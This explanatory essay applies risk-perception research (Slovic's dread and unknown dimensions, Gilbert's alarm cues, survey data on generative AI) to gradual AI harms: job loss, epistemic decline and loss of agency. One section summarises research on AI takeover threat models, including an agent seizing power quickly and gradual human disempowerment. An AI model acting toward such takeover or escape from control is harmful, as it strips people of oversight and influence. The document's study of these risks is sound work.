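# Where gradual AI harms fall on the dread and unknown dimensions of risk perception

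## Slow AI harms and the study of perceived risk

Perceived risk is how risky people judge a hazard to be, as distinct from its measured or estimated harm. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first mostly for technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. They found that a hazard's death toll only partly explains how risky it seems. Perceived risk also depends on whether people dread the hazard, whether they can control it, whether it is new, and whether it could harm many people in one event.

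Artificial intelligence (AI) brings a kind of hazard that studies of perceived risk seldom covered. Besides accidents and attacks, researchers expect slow AI harms, which build up through many small steps with no single damaging event. Jobs may disappear, people may become worse at finding out what is true, and decisions may pass from people to machines. Research on older hazards gives some grounds for predicting how the public will perceive these harms, which is a separate question from how large they will be.

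### How lay people and experts ranked thirty hazards

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to judge the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies. Three were lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of the Active Club (a business and service club). The fourth consisted of people with professional experience of risk assessment. *Rating the Risks* (1979) reports that respondents ranked the items, then gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. Slovic reprinted the resulting ranks in *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987). Some of them follow, with 1 as the riskiest.

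| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

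All the groups rated cars and guns as high risks. They disagreed about nuclear power, which two of the lay groups ranked first and the experts ranked in the lower half of the list. The experts ranked X-rays as much riskier than the lay groups did.

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' judgments followed those estimates closely, with a correlation of 0.92, and the researchers concluded that experts treated "risk" and "annual deaths" as the same thing. For the lay groups the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.62, so something else was affecting their answers, partly the thought of a disaster. When respondents estimated how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40 percent gave a figure above 10,000, and more than a quarter said 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a technical assessment of the time,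 put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths (excluding later cancers) and the odds against it in the next year at about two million to one. Fear of disaster may well explain the rank of nuclear power, but it cannot explain the rest of the list, because few of the other items could produce a disaster.

The expert column should be read with some caution. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) describes the early expert sample as a mixed group of 15 people. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviews the nine studies then available and finds little evidence that experts' judgments of risk differ from the public's or are more accurate. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect judgments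 of risk. A gap between lay and expert opinion about AI would therefore not be enough to show that the public is mistaken. These criticisms do not undermine the narrower finding that the lay groups' idea of risk included more than the number of deaths.

### From Starr's question to two dimensions

The research grew out of the question "how safe is safe enough?", which the American engineer Chauncey Starr raised in 1969. In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, Starr assumed that society had already reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial and error, so accident statistics would reveal them. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, and people seemed to tolerate much greater risks when they took them voluntarily. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to the same data and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities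 and about 6 for involuntary ones, the latter from only three usable points. They also objected, more basically, that accident records show the actual level of a risk but not how people perceive it, and people accept or reject risks according to their perception.

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people about risks directly, in a 1978 study that took Starr's question as its title. In their method, which became known as the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings. In *Rating the Risks*, respondents scored the thirty items on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk by choice and whether its effects are delayed. Two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern in the scores. Dread risk combines the feeling of dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential (the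 degree to which people think a hazard could harm many at once), fatal consequences and unfair distribution. Unknown risk combines being unobservable, new, delayed in effect and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of all nine scales, which fits its place at the top of two lay lists.

### Gilbert's four alarm cues

A second and more popular account comes from Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard University. Gilbert (2006), in *If only gay sex caused global warming*, asked why the United States spent billions on preventing terrorism and next to nothing on preventing climate change. His answer was that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, all of which terrorism has and climate change lacks. The features serve here as alarm cues:

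- *Intentional*: somebody means to do the harm. Gilbert's example is that people worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody, than about influenza, which kills hundreds of thousands a year.
- *Immoral*: the threat offends people's sense of decency, as an insult or a desecrated flag does and the chemistry of the atmosphere does not.
- *Immediate*: the danger is present now. People duck a baseball in milliseconds but have had little evolutionary practice with dangers decades away.
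- *Abrupt*: the change is fast enough to notice. Los Angeles drivers put up with traffic that thickened over decades, and Gilbert thinks they would have revolted had it thickened in a day.

The last two are easy to confuse. A harm that is already under way can still develop slowly, and one that is twenty years away can happen suddenly.

The piece is a newspaper essay about climate change. Gilbert argues from evolution and examples and reports no experiment, so each cue needs its own evidence, which the examples do not provide. Unlike influenza, the anthrax sent by post was deliberate, but it was also strange, frightening and new, and psychometric researchers would expect those qualities alone to alarm people. The two accounts also seem to disagree about delay. Gilbert treats it as a reason people fail to worry, but in the psychometric work it is a feature of unknown risks, and nuclear power,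 which lay people feared most, scored high on it.

The cues a hazard carries also depend on how it is framed and whom it affects. In a 2019 interview carried by Spokane Public Radio, the presenter suggested that the young activist Greta Thunberg had recast climate change as a wrong that older people were doing to younger ones. Gilbert agreed that this was effective. He also accepted that farmers with ruined crops already feel the threat as a present one. Perceptions of AI may vary in the same way, with one worker seeing a change as progress and a colleague seeing it as betrayal.

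### Three slow harms, with a case for each

All three slow AI harms closely resemble entries in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a public database of more than 1,700 AI risks. Those entries cover a decline in employment, the loss of a shared reality and the loss of human agency. People perceive specific harms rather than broad headings like these, so a concrete case helps.

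Job loss, as a slow harm, is a fall in the number of people an occupation employs as AI takes over parts of the work. In the customer service office of an insurance company, for example, some clerks retire or move on every year. Because an AI system handles the simpler enquiries, the manager does not fill most of the vacancies. After some years half the desks are empty, although the company has dismissed nobody.

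Recent US data roughly fit this pattern. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee 2025, revised November 2026) scored occupations by how much of their work successive generations of AI could do. Between early 2023 and mid-2026, overall employment did not fall in occupations whose scores rose more. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of the rise in score, mostly in office and customer service jobs. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, which suggests that their numbers fell because fewer people entered these jobs, not because employers laid more people off.

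Whether AI caused the decline is still disputed, and Dominski and colleagues do not claim that it did. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, find a similar relative decline in two public data sets, though in one of them it nearly vanishes under a different calculation. They also find that the recessions of 2001 and 2008 had comparable effects, and conclude that the change cannot be attributed to AI from such data. This uncertainty matters for the study of perceived risk because job seekers face it too. They have no way of knowing whether AI is the reason a post no longer exists, and may not know that the post ever existed.

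Epistemic decline is a gradual loss of people's ability, alone or together, to find out and agree on what is true. The case here is a group of people who stop checking doubtful claims because an AI assistant gives them an answer. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives a small example, in which 14 participants (21 percent of the sample) moved over four weeks from judging news stories for themselves to accepting the assistant's verdict. One of them at first felt that the conversations were teaching useful habits, but by the fourth week reported having been "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the fact-checking.

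The study was small and short, and as its title indicates, the conversations did reduce false beliefs. That benefit matters here because a person who is getting better answers has little occasion to notice a fading skill. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) suggests how the skill might fade. A search engine returns sources that may disagree, so the user has to compare them, whereas a conversational system does the searching, comparing and summarising and gives one fluent reply. The user may then feel well informed while losing the means to check. This part of the position paper is an argument from earlier research on automation, in which people tended to accept confident recommendations and check less.

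Loss of agency is a gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI systems until people have little real influence over outcomes. For example, a city office that awards housing benefit might start by having an AI system sort the applications. Next, the system drafts the decisions and an official signs them. Later, the official reads only the unusual ones. Then the system takes over appeals, and finally it proposes changes to the eligibility rules, which the council passes because no councillor understands the old rules well enough to object. Each step saves money, and the office could have reversed any of them at the time.

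Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument that AI could gradually harm whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Once AI can do that work more cheaply, people are needed less, and their votes and purchases have less influence. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Eventually people are "disempowered", meaning that they cannot command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an earlier stage that may look fine, in which the economy grows, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, while politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

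### Gradual and sudden loss of control

Most discussion of AI escaping human control has concerned a very capable system seizing power quickly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares this sudden scenario with a gradual one. In the sudden scenario, a single AI agent takes a chain of actions that leads directly to catastrophe, whether or not it intends the result. In the gradual scenario, many agents contribute through their interactions to an outcome that nobody intends, and there is no single defining event.

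The distinction is not entirely clear, because Chin also allows for gradual weakening that ends in a sudden failure, as in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. The move to automated trading that made the crash possible took years. The housing benefit office, by contrast, may never have a sudden failure.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice and resist gradual AI harms, or might resist and fail, since companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to sway both policy and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible because the gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and omit the kind that slows them down, such as protest, political conflict and changes of mind. People act on their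 interpretation of a situation, and a rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might weaken. Still, it identifies the central question, which is whether the public will come to see a slow harm as a serious risk while people still have leverage. If so, the harm may not reach its full extent.

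Where a gradual AI harm falls on the dread and unknown dimensions depends in part on how it looks to people in the customer service office, in conversation with the assistant, or in the queue at the housing benefit office. The three cases may well differ in which of the qualities that raise perceived risk they have. The older ratings do not automatically apply to them, since an unfilled vacancy, for example, has no annual death toll to over- or underestimate.

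## How ratings are turned into a map of dread and unknown risk

Researchers calculate dread risk and unknown risk from questionnaire ratings, then test whether a hazard's position on these two dimensions predicts its perceived risk. For AI, what respondents had in mind matters a great deal, because a rating of the technology is not a rating of any one harm from it.

### From answers to averages

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study of thirty hazards with almost the same wording. In August 2013, 75 Americans recruited online rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. The table shows what the two ends of each scale mean and the average ratings for three of the hazards.

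| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 | 1.82 |
| Delay | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 5.74 | 3.14 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.29 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 3.52 | 5.42 |
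| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 4.90 | 6.42 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 5.97 | 2.01 | 2.33 |
| Dread | common | dread | 5.28 | 2.49 | 1.61 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 | 3.42 |

Several of the questions refer to death or injury, so they apply poorly to a harm like job loss. The dread question asks whether people have learned to live with the risk and can think about it "reasonably calmly", or have a great dread of it "on the level of a gut reaction".

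Each hazard is now a row of nine averages, which hide a good deal of disagreement. On a measure of agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the respondents reached only 0.28 for dread and 0.37 for overall risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, accept this loss of detail because averages allow a steadier comparison between technologies. The loss limits what the map can be used for, as explained below.

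In matrix notation, the averages form a table *X* with *n* rows, one per hazard, and *p* columns, one per scale. Here *n* is 30 and *p* is 9. Some scales spread the hazards out more than others do, so researchers first standardise each column:

*z*ᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the average rating of hazard *i* on scale *j*, *m*ⱼ is the mean of that scale over all the hazards, and *s*ⱼ is its standard deviation, a measure of how far the hazards typically lie from the mean. The dread scale had a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 0.92, so nuclear power, rated 5.28, has a standardised score of 2.65, and bicycles, rated 1.61, have a score of −1.34. A hazard's position depends on the other hazards in the study. If the list had consisted of nerve gas, reactor accidents and plane crashes, nuclear power might have been average.

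### From nine scales to two components

The next step is to correlate the scales with one another across the hazards:

*R* = *Z*ᵀ*Z* / *n*

*Z* is the standardised table, and *Z*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The result, *R*, has nine rows and nine columns. Each entry shows how closely the hazards' ratings on two scales match, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

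In the 2013 ratings, hazards with high dread also tended to be fatal (a correlation of 0.75) and to kill many people at once (0.68). Hazards that the people exposed to them knew little about tended to be delayed in effect (0.77) and new (0.86, once both scales run in the same direction). Correlations between these two groups of scales were mostly weaker. For example, dread correlated at only −0.19 with lack of knowledge among those exposed. But the two groups were not fully separate, because poorly known hazards also tended to be less fatal (−0.67).

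Principal components analysis summarises such a pattern with fewer numbers. It splits *R* into three parts:

*R* = *V*Λ*V*ᵀ

Each column of *V* contains a weight for each of the nine standardised scales, and the weighted sum of the scales is called a component. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most from hazard to hazard. The second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Λ lists the variance each component accounts for, and these variances always add up to the number of scales.

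Suppose the questionnaire had asked only about dread and severity, which correlate at 0.75. The first component would weight the two scales equally and account for 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 of the total variance of 2, or 87.5 percent. One number per hazard could therefore replace two ratings with little loss of information.

With nine scales, researchers in this tradition usually keep two components. They then calculate the loadings, which are the correlations between the original scales and the components, and rotate them:

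*L* = *V*₂Λ₂^½ and *L*\* = *LT*

The subscript 2 means that only the first two components remain, and *T* rotates the two axes together around the origin. *Rating the Risks* used varimax rotation, which makes the components easier to interpret by turning the axes toward an angle where each component has a few high loadings and many close to zero. The rotation doesn't change the distances between hazards. The study found the same two components in all three lay groups and among the experts.

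After the analysis, researchers name each component by looking at which scales load highly on it and choosing a word that seems to cover them. "Dread risk" therefore covers more than dread, so a hazard can score fairly high on it without frightening anybody very much.

### Positions and predictions

Each hazard gets its two coordinates from its own standardised ratings:

*F* = *Z**V*₂Λ₂^(−½)*T*

The researcher multiplies a hazard's nine standardised ratings by the weights for a component and adds up the results. Nuclear power scores 2.65 on dread, 2.46 on catastrophic potential and 1.65 on severity, and all three ratings push it far along the dread axis.

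The last step is a regression, which tests whether the position predicts how risky people say the hazard is:

perceived riskᵢ = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × dreadᵢ + *b*₂ × unknownᵢ + *e*ᵢ

The coefficient *b*₁ is the rise in perceived risk associated with a one-unit rise in dread risk when unknown risk stays the same, and *b*₂ is the equivalent for unknown risk. The remainder, *e*ᵢ, is the part of perceived risk that the two coordinates don't predict. Respondents rate overall risk in a separate question, so the method doesn't guarantee that the coordinates will predict it.

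The map predicts lay people's perceptions of risk fairly well, mostly because of dread risk. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed the ratings of 95 lay respondents and correlated each quality with perceived risk across thirty hazards. The correlations were 0.71 for severity, 0.68 for dread and 0.30 for catastrophic potential. They were 0.24 for knowledge of the risk, whether among scientists or the people exposed, and 0.05 for familiarity.

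The correlations for voluntariness and control were also close to zero, at −0.05 and −0.07. These results fit poorly with the common belief that people fear whatever they cannot control, and with Starr's emphasis on voluntary risk. Control may still matter, though. Items such as surgery and driving differ in many ways besides how much control the patient or driver has, and a simple correlation across thirty such different items may hide an effect.

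*Rating the Risks* reports a stronger result. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with respondents' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgments of two lay groups almost perfectly. This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because estimating how many people a hazard kills is already close to judging how risky it is. The experts' risk judgments were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

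### The map of 81 hazards

Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* contains the best-known map, with 81 hazards and 18 qualities. The diagrams printed with its various versions name sixteen of the qualities, here in the form that raises a hazard's score:

- *Dread risk*: uncontrollable, dreaded, globally catastrophic, fatal, unfairly distributed, able to harm many people at once, dangerous to future generations, hard to reduce, increasing, involuntary, and likely to affect the respondent personally.
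- *Unknown risk*: not observable, unknown to those exposed, delayed in effect, new, and unknown to science.

According to Slovic and colleagues, the number of people exposed to a hazard formed a third dimension in several studies, separate from dread and unknown risk.

On the map, nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both dread risk and unknown risk. Microwave ovens and water chlorination score high on unknown risk but low on dread risk. Large dams, nerve gas and commercial aviation score high on dread risk but low on unknown risk. Bicycles, power mowers and recreational boating score low on both.

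The map also has separate entries for different harms from the same activity. Smoking appears once for disease and once for fires, and coal mining once for disease and once for accidents. In both pairs, the disease ranks higher on unknown risk than the sudden event, as one would expect of a harm that takes years to appear. Slow harms from AI could differ from an AI accident in the same way, but the map would show this only if respondents rated them separately.

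Slovic and colleagues also asked how strictly the government should regulate each hazard. People wanted greater risk reduction and stricter regulation mainly for hazards that scored higher on dread risk. A new, poorly understood hazard that people don't dread would therefore attract less pressure for regulation than a familiar one that they do. Unknown risk does seem important for signal potential, the degree to which people take one event as a warning of worse to come.

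The link between perceived risk and demand for action may be weaker now than in 1978. Respondents in both the 1978 study and its repetition said how much safer each hazard would have to become before its risk was acceptable. In 1978, their answers correlated with perceived risk at 0.75 or 0.66, depending on the group. In the repetition, Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.25 and 0.19, too low to distinguish from chance with thirty hazards. Their respondents rated handguns the riskiest item, yet on average considered the current risk from handguns roughly acceptable. If this pattern is general, the public could come to see a gradual AI harm as risky without wanting much done about it.

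### Generative AI among seven digital threats

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) applied the psychometric paradigm to seven digital threats, including generative AI. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers who used digital tools in their jobs, about half of them in the IT sector, answered an online questionnaire. They read a short description of each threat, rated its overall risk from 1 (not risky at all) to 7 (very risky), and then rated it on nine qualities, also from 1 to 7.

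Carbone and colleagues simplified the calculation. They assigned each quality to a dimension in advance, checked that the ratings fitted this structure acceptably, and then took plain averages:

dread = (uncontrollable + many exposed + terrifying + fatal + involuntary) / 5

unknown = (delayed + new + unknown to workers + unknown to experts) / 4

The scores use fixed weights of a fifth and a quarter instead of the weights that a components analysis would have produced. This makes them easier to understand but more dependent on the researchers' choice of items. The average scores for the seven threats were as follows.

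| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online credential theft (passwords, PINs) | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing (deceptive emails) | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

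Generative AI ranked fourth of the seven threats on dread, with a score of 4.39. It ranked first on unknown risk, at 4.50, almost a point above the next threat. Yet the workers rated its overall risk at 3.94, lower than everything except ordinary internet browsing.

Carbone and colleagues place generative AI in the corner of the map where dread and unknown risk are both high. Comparing this position with that of nuclear reactors, which are in the same corner of Slovic's map, would be misleading because Slovic's positions are relative to 81 hazards that include nerve gas and fallout from nuclear weapons. In Carbone's study, six of the seven threats scored above the middle of the dread scale, and malware was the most dreaded.

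A dread score of about 4.4 can also occur without much fear. For example, a worker might rate generative AI as hard to control (5), very widespread (7) and largely involuntary (5), but not especially terrifying (3) or deadly (2), which averages 4.4. This questionnaire counts the number of people exposed towards dread, although this number formed a separate dimension in some older studies. It has no question about killing many people at once. The published averages do not show which of the five ratings raised the score for AI.

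Across the seven threats, average dread and average overall risk correlate at about 0.75. Without generative AI the correlation is about 0.91, so the workers rated AI as less risky than its dread score would suggest. Seven threats are too few for a firm conclusion, but the descriptions the workers read offer a likely reason. Carbone and colleagues described malware as able to damage a computer system, and identity theft as something criminals do to commit fraud. They described generative AI, without mentioning any harm, as a technology that produces texts, images and videos like those people make, and gave ChatGPT as one example.

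The result therefore gives a position for the technology as a whole. One worker may have thought of confidential data leaking through a chatbot, another of fake videos, and a third of losing a job, while many may have thought mainly of a useful tool. The average mixes all of these, so 4.39 is not the dread score of job loss, and 4.50 does not show that people find epistemic decline mysterious. To place the three slow harms on the map, researchers would have to describe each one and ask people to rate it, as Slovic did with smoking and coal mining. This should be feasible, because the dimensions hardly changed when Slovic and colleagues divided nuclear power into waste transport, uranium mining and reactor accidents.

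The position may also have moved since April 2025. The thirty hazards that Fox-Glassman and Weber studied seemed, on average, older and better known in 2013 than in 1978. Workers who have used a chatbot every day for another year or two may no longer consider it new.

### Predicting averages and predicting individuals

The largest test of the method so far is the Basel Risk Norms, ratings of 1,004 items that include vaccination, nuclear energy and AI. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) had 1,506 people rate how risky or safe the items were and another 2,360 rate them on the nine usual qualities. Using different people for the two tasks improves on the early studies, because respondents could not make their risk ratings match their ratings of the qualities.

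The nine average ratings together explained 81.8 percent of the variance in average perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues obtained this figure by repeatedly fitting the model to most of the items and testing its predictions on the rest. However, the ratings are old as evidence about AI, because data collection ended in October 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT.

The support for the two dimensions is weaker. The first component resembled dread risk and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, so it alone accounts for about 67 percent of the variance in perceived risk (0.82 squared). But the second explained only slightly more of the variance in the nine ratings than the third, fourth or fifth did, and it did not match unknown risk. Newness and some of the ratings of knowledge were related to the first component at least as closely as to the second. With a thousand varied items,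 the map therefore looks more like one strong dimension and several weak ones. Unknown risk may be prominent partly because earlier studies used small sets of hazards.

Hussain and colleagues also predicted perceived risk without asking people to rate the qualities of each hazard. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning, based either on the words that occur near it in text or on the words people associate with it. The two kinds combined explained 79.4 percent of the variation in perceived risk, about as much as the nine ratings. Adding the free-association embeddings to the nine ratings raised the share to 91 percent. Part of the gain came from emotional associations, so the standard questionnaire evidently missed some of how hazards make people feel. The researchers do not take this as a rejection of the psychometric paradigm, and the overlap between the two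 methods suggests that its founders chose their questions well.

All these percentages are for average ratings, and the figures for individuals are much lower. In the study by Carbone and colleagues, workers' overall risk ratings of generative AI correlated at 0.47 with their dread scores and at −0.05 with their unknown scores. Workers who dreaded generative AI more tended to rate it as riskier, but those who found it less familiar did not. Dread accounted for only 22 percent (0.47 squared) of the variation in workers' risk ratings. The correlation with dread was higher for generative AI than for any other threat in the study. For sharing information on social media, it was 0.26, so dread accounted for about 7 percent of the variation.

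A correlation across hazards shows whether people consider the more dreaded hazards riskier, while a correlation within one hazard shows whether the people who dread it more also rate it as riskier. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that there is no logical reason why the two should agree. In their reanalysis of the thirty hazards, the correlation between dread and perceived risk was 0.68 across hazards but on average 0.19 within a hazard. For severity and perceived risk, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.26.

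Slovic and colleagues give several reasons why individual correlations are low. Some people answer carelessly, and their mistakes average out only when the hazard is the unit of analysis. People also use the rating scale differently, so a 6 from a cautious respondent may reflect as much alarm as a 7 from someone else. And when almost everyone agrees about a hazard, the ratings vary too little to produce a high correlation. The correlation between dread and perceived risk was almost zero for bicycles (0.07) and modest for nuclear power (0.24), about which people disagreed more.

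These explanations are reasonable but probably incomplete. Carbone and colleagues averaged five ratings into each dread score, which should reduce careless errors, yet most of the variation remained. Their correlations may even be somewhat too high, because respondents who favour large numbers will give them to both dread and risk. Slovic and colleagues tried to remove this effect by standardising each person's answers.

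Carbone and colleagues also sorted the workers into four types. Workers of one type dreaded most of the threats but felt they understood them, while those of another were both fearful and uncertain. The types are better treated as tendencies because they overlap so much, with a separation score of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (overlapping) to 1 (completely separate). Even so, workers of every type found AI the least familiar of the seven threats.

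For slow AI harms, the map may help predict whether the public as a whole will consider job loss riskier than, say, online fraud, but it is little help in predicting which of two clerks in the same insurance office will worry about job loss.

### Sjöberg's criticism

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg became the most persistent critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty matters little, and that researchers have measured dread inappropriately. Others have replicated the findings many times, but Sjöberg does not accept this as a defence because, in his view, nearly all of them used the same misleading method.

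Sjöberg's complaint about unexplained variance is compatible with the 81.8 percent figure in the Basel Risk Norms, because the complaint can hold for individuals while the figure holds for averages. A defender can reply, as Slovic and colleagues did in the 1980s, that the paradigm arose to explain why people treat some hazards differently from others. That reply is fair as long as nobody uses the map to explain why one person is more worried than another. But communicators who want to reassure or warn particular people often need that explanation, so Sjöberg's criticism is more serious for them.

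The defenders' own data support Sjöberg on novelty. Familiarity correlated at 0.05 with perceived risk across their thirty hazards, and among the Italian workers, unknown risk was almost unrelated to the perceived risk of generative AI. The newness of AI is therefore a weak reason to expect people to rate its harms as large.

The complaint about dread also has some force, because the standard question offers a choice between a risk people have learned to live with and one they dread, and somebody can live with a hazard for years and still dread it. A clerk who has watched colleagues leave one after another may do both. The question also asks about people in general, so a respondent can answer it without feeling any dread.

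The argument about replication is harder to settle, but other methods produce different results. Slovic and colleagues describe an open-ended survey about industrial facilities in which respondents did not spontaneously mention concern for future generations, although people express that concern when given a rating scale for it. In another study, people judged directly how similar pairs of hazards were. They put homicide close to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the usual qualities were very different from theirs. Researchers can also leave out a quality that matters, such as whether people consider the harm immoral. Slovic and colleagues concede that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk.

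### Control and voluntariness as a separate dimension

The dimensions also depend on which hazards are rated and on which scales. McDaniels, Axelrod and Slovic (1995), in *Characterizing perception of ecological risk*, had 68 students rate 65 items on thirty scales about risks to the natural environment. The ratings produced five dimensions, including impact on species, benefits to humans and avoidability. This shows that the number of dimensions is not fixed at two, but it is hardly an attack on the method, since Slovic was one of the researchers.

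*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) tested the structure on the American public's perceptions of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together for all four risks. Lack of knowledge among the public and lack of knowledge among scientists also formed a consistent group. Lack of control and involuntary exposure grouped less consistently, and for two of the risks they formed a third dimension, separate from dread and unknown risk.

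In the original 1978 analysis, involuntary exposure was grouped with newness and delayed effects under unknown risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study, it contributed more strongly to dread, as did lack of control. The samples may explain part of the difference, since the 1978 respondents were a much more uniform group, made up of members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses.

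This instability matters most for loss of agency, where lack of control is itself the harm. An applicant for housing benefit may feel that no one can control the AI system's decision, without finding it at all terrifying or deadly. Averaging those answers into one dread score would put the system near the middle of the scale, next to a hazard that people find moderately frightening and moderately controllable. Surveys of loss of agency should therefore report control and voluntariness separately from dread.

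## Dread ratings of job loss, epistemic decline and loss of agency

The dread dimension covers eight main qualities besides catastrophic potential. The table places job loss, epistemic decline and loss of agency on each of them, and "high" means the quality should push the harm towards the dreaded end. The placements are inferences from how each harm works, because the ratings described so far are for other hazards or for AI as a whole. For some qualities, surveys of opinion about AI in general provide useful but indirect evidence.

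| Quality | Job loss | Epistemic decline | Loss of agency | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt dread | mixed | low | low | inferred; concern about AI in general measured |
| Fatality | low | low | low | inferred |
| Involuntary exposure | high | low | high | inferred |
| Lack of control | mixed | mixed | high | inferred; felt control over AI in general measured |
| Unfair distribution | high | low | mixed | inferred |
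| Threat to future generations | mixed | mixed | high | inferred |
| Hard to reduce | mixed | mixed | high | inferred; confidence in government and companies measured |
| Increasing | high | mixed | mixed | inferred; felt change from AI in general measured |

### Felt dread and fatality

The feeling of dread probably raises perceived risk because people treat it as evidence. McDaniels and colleagues cite work by Alhakami and Slovic suggesting that people judge something's risks and benefits partly by whether it feels good or bad.

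Job loss has a mixed dread rating. A clerk in the insurance office who has a mortgage may well dread redundancy, but the manager has dismissed nobody and colleagues leave for ordinary reasons. Epistemic decline rates low on dread because talking to a helpful assistant is pleasant and leaves the user feeling informed. Loss of agency probably rates low too. An applicant may be furious when the housing benefit office refuses a claim, but anger is different from dread, and the standard scale does not measure it.

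Surveys of general feeling about AI do not establish whether people dread these harms. SSRS (2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll from June 2026 in which 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years to around four in ten. The questions differ, and people can be concerned about AI without feeling any gut-level fear.

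All three slow AI harms are low on fatality, the quality most closely related to perceived risk in the reanalysis by Slovic and colleagues. Losing a job or a benefit can damage a person's health, but few respondents would picture a death.

People can still see a hazard as very risky when they don't dread it much. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 ratings, smoking scored only 2.69 out of 7 on dread, and respondents considered it voluntary and fairly controllable. Yet it tied for third among the thirty hazards on perceived risk. Smoking, like epistemic decline, does its harm through many small acts that people choose. But respondents also thought that smokers knew the risks well and that the consequences were often fatal. A harm that kills nobody would need some other well-known consequence to be seen as equally risky.

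### Voluntary risks and Starr's factor of 1,000

Respondents use the voluntariness scale to rate whether people take on a risk by choice, marking the midpoint if some do and others do not. Choice could lower perceived risk because people who choose a risk usually want its benefit and have nobody else to resent for it.

Starr estimated that, for the same benefit, the public accepts risks from voluntary activities such as skiing that are roughly 1,000 times as great as those it tolerates from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. His estimate concerns acceptance, which may differ from perceived risk, since a skier can consider skiing dangerous and still go.

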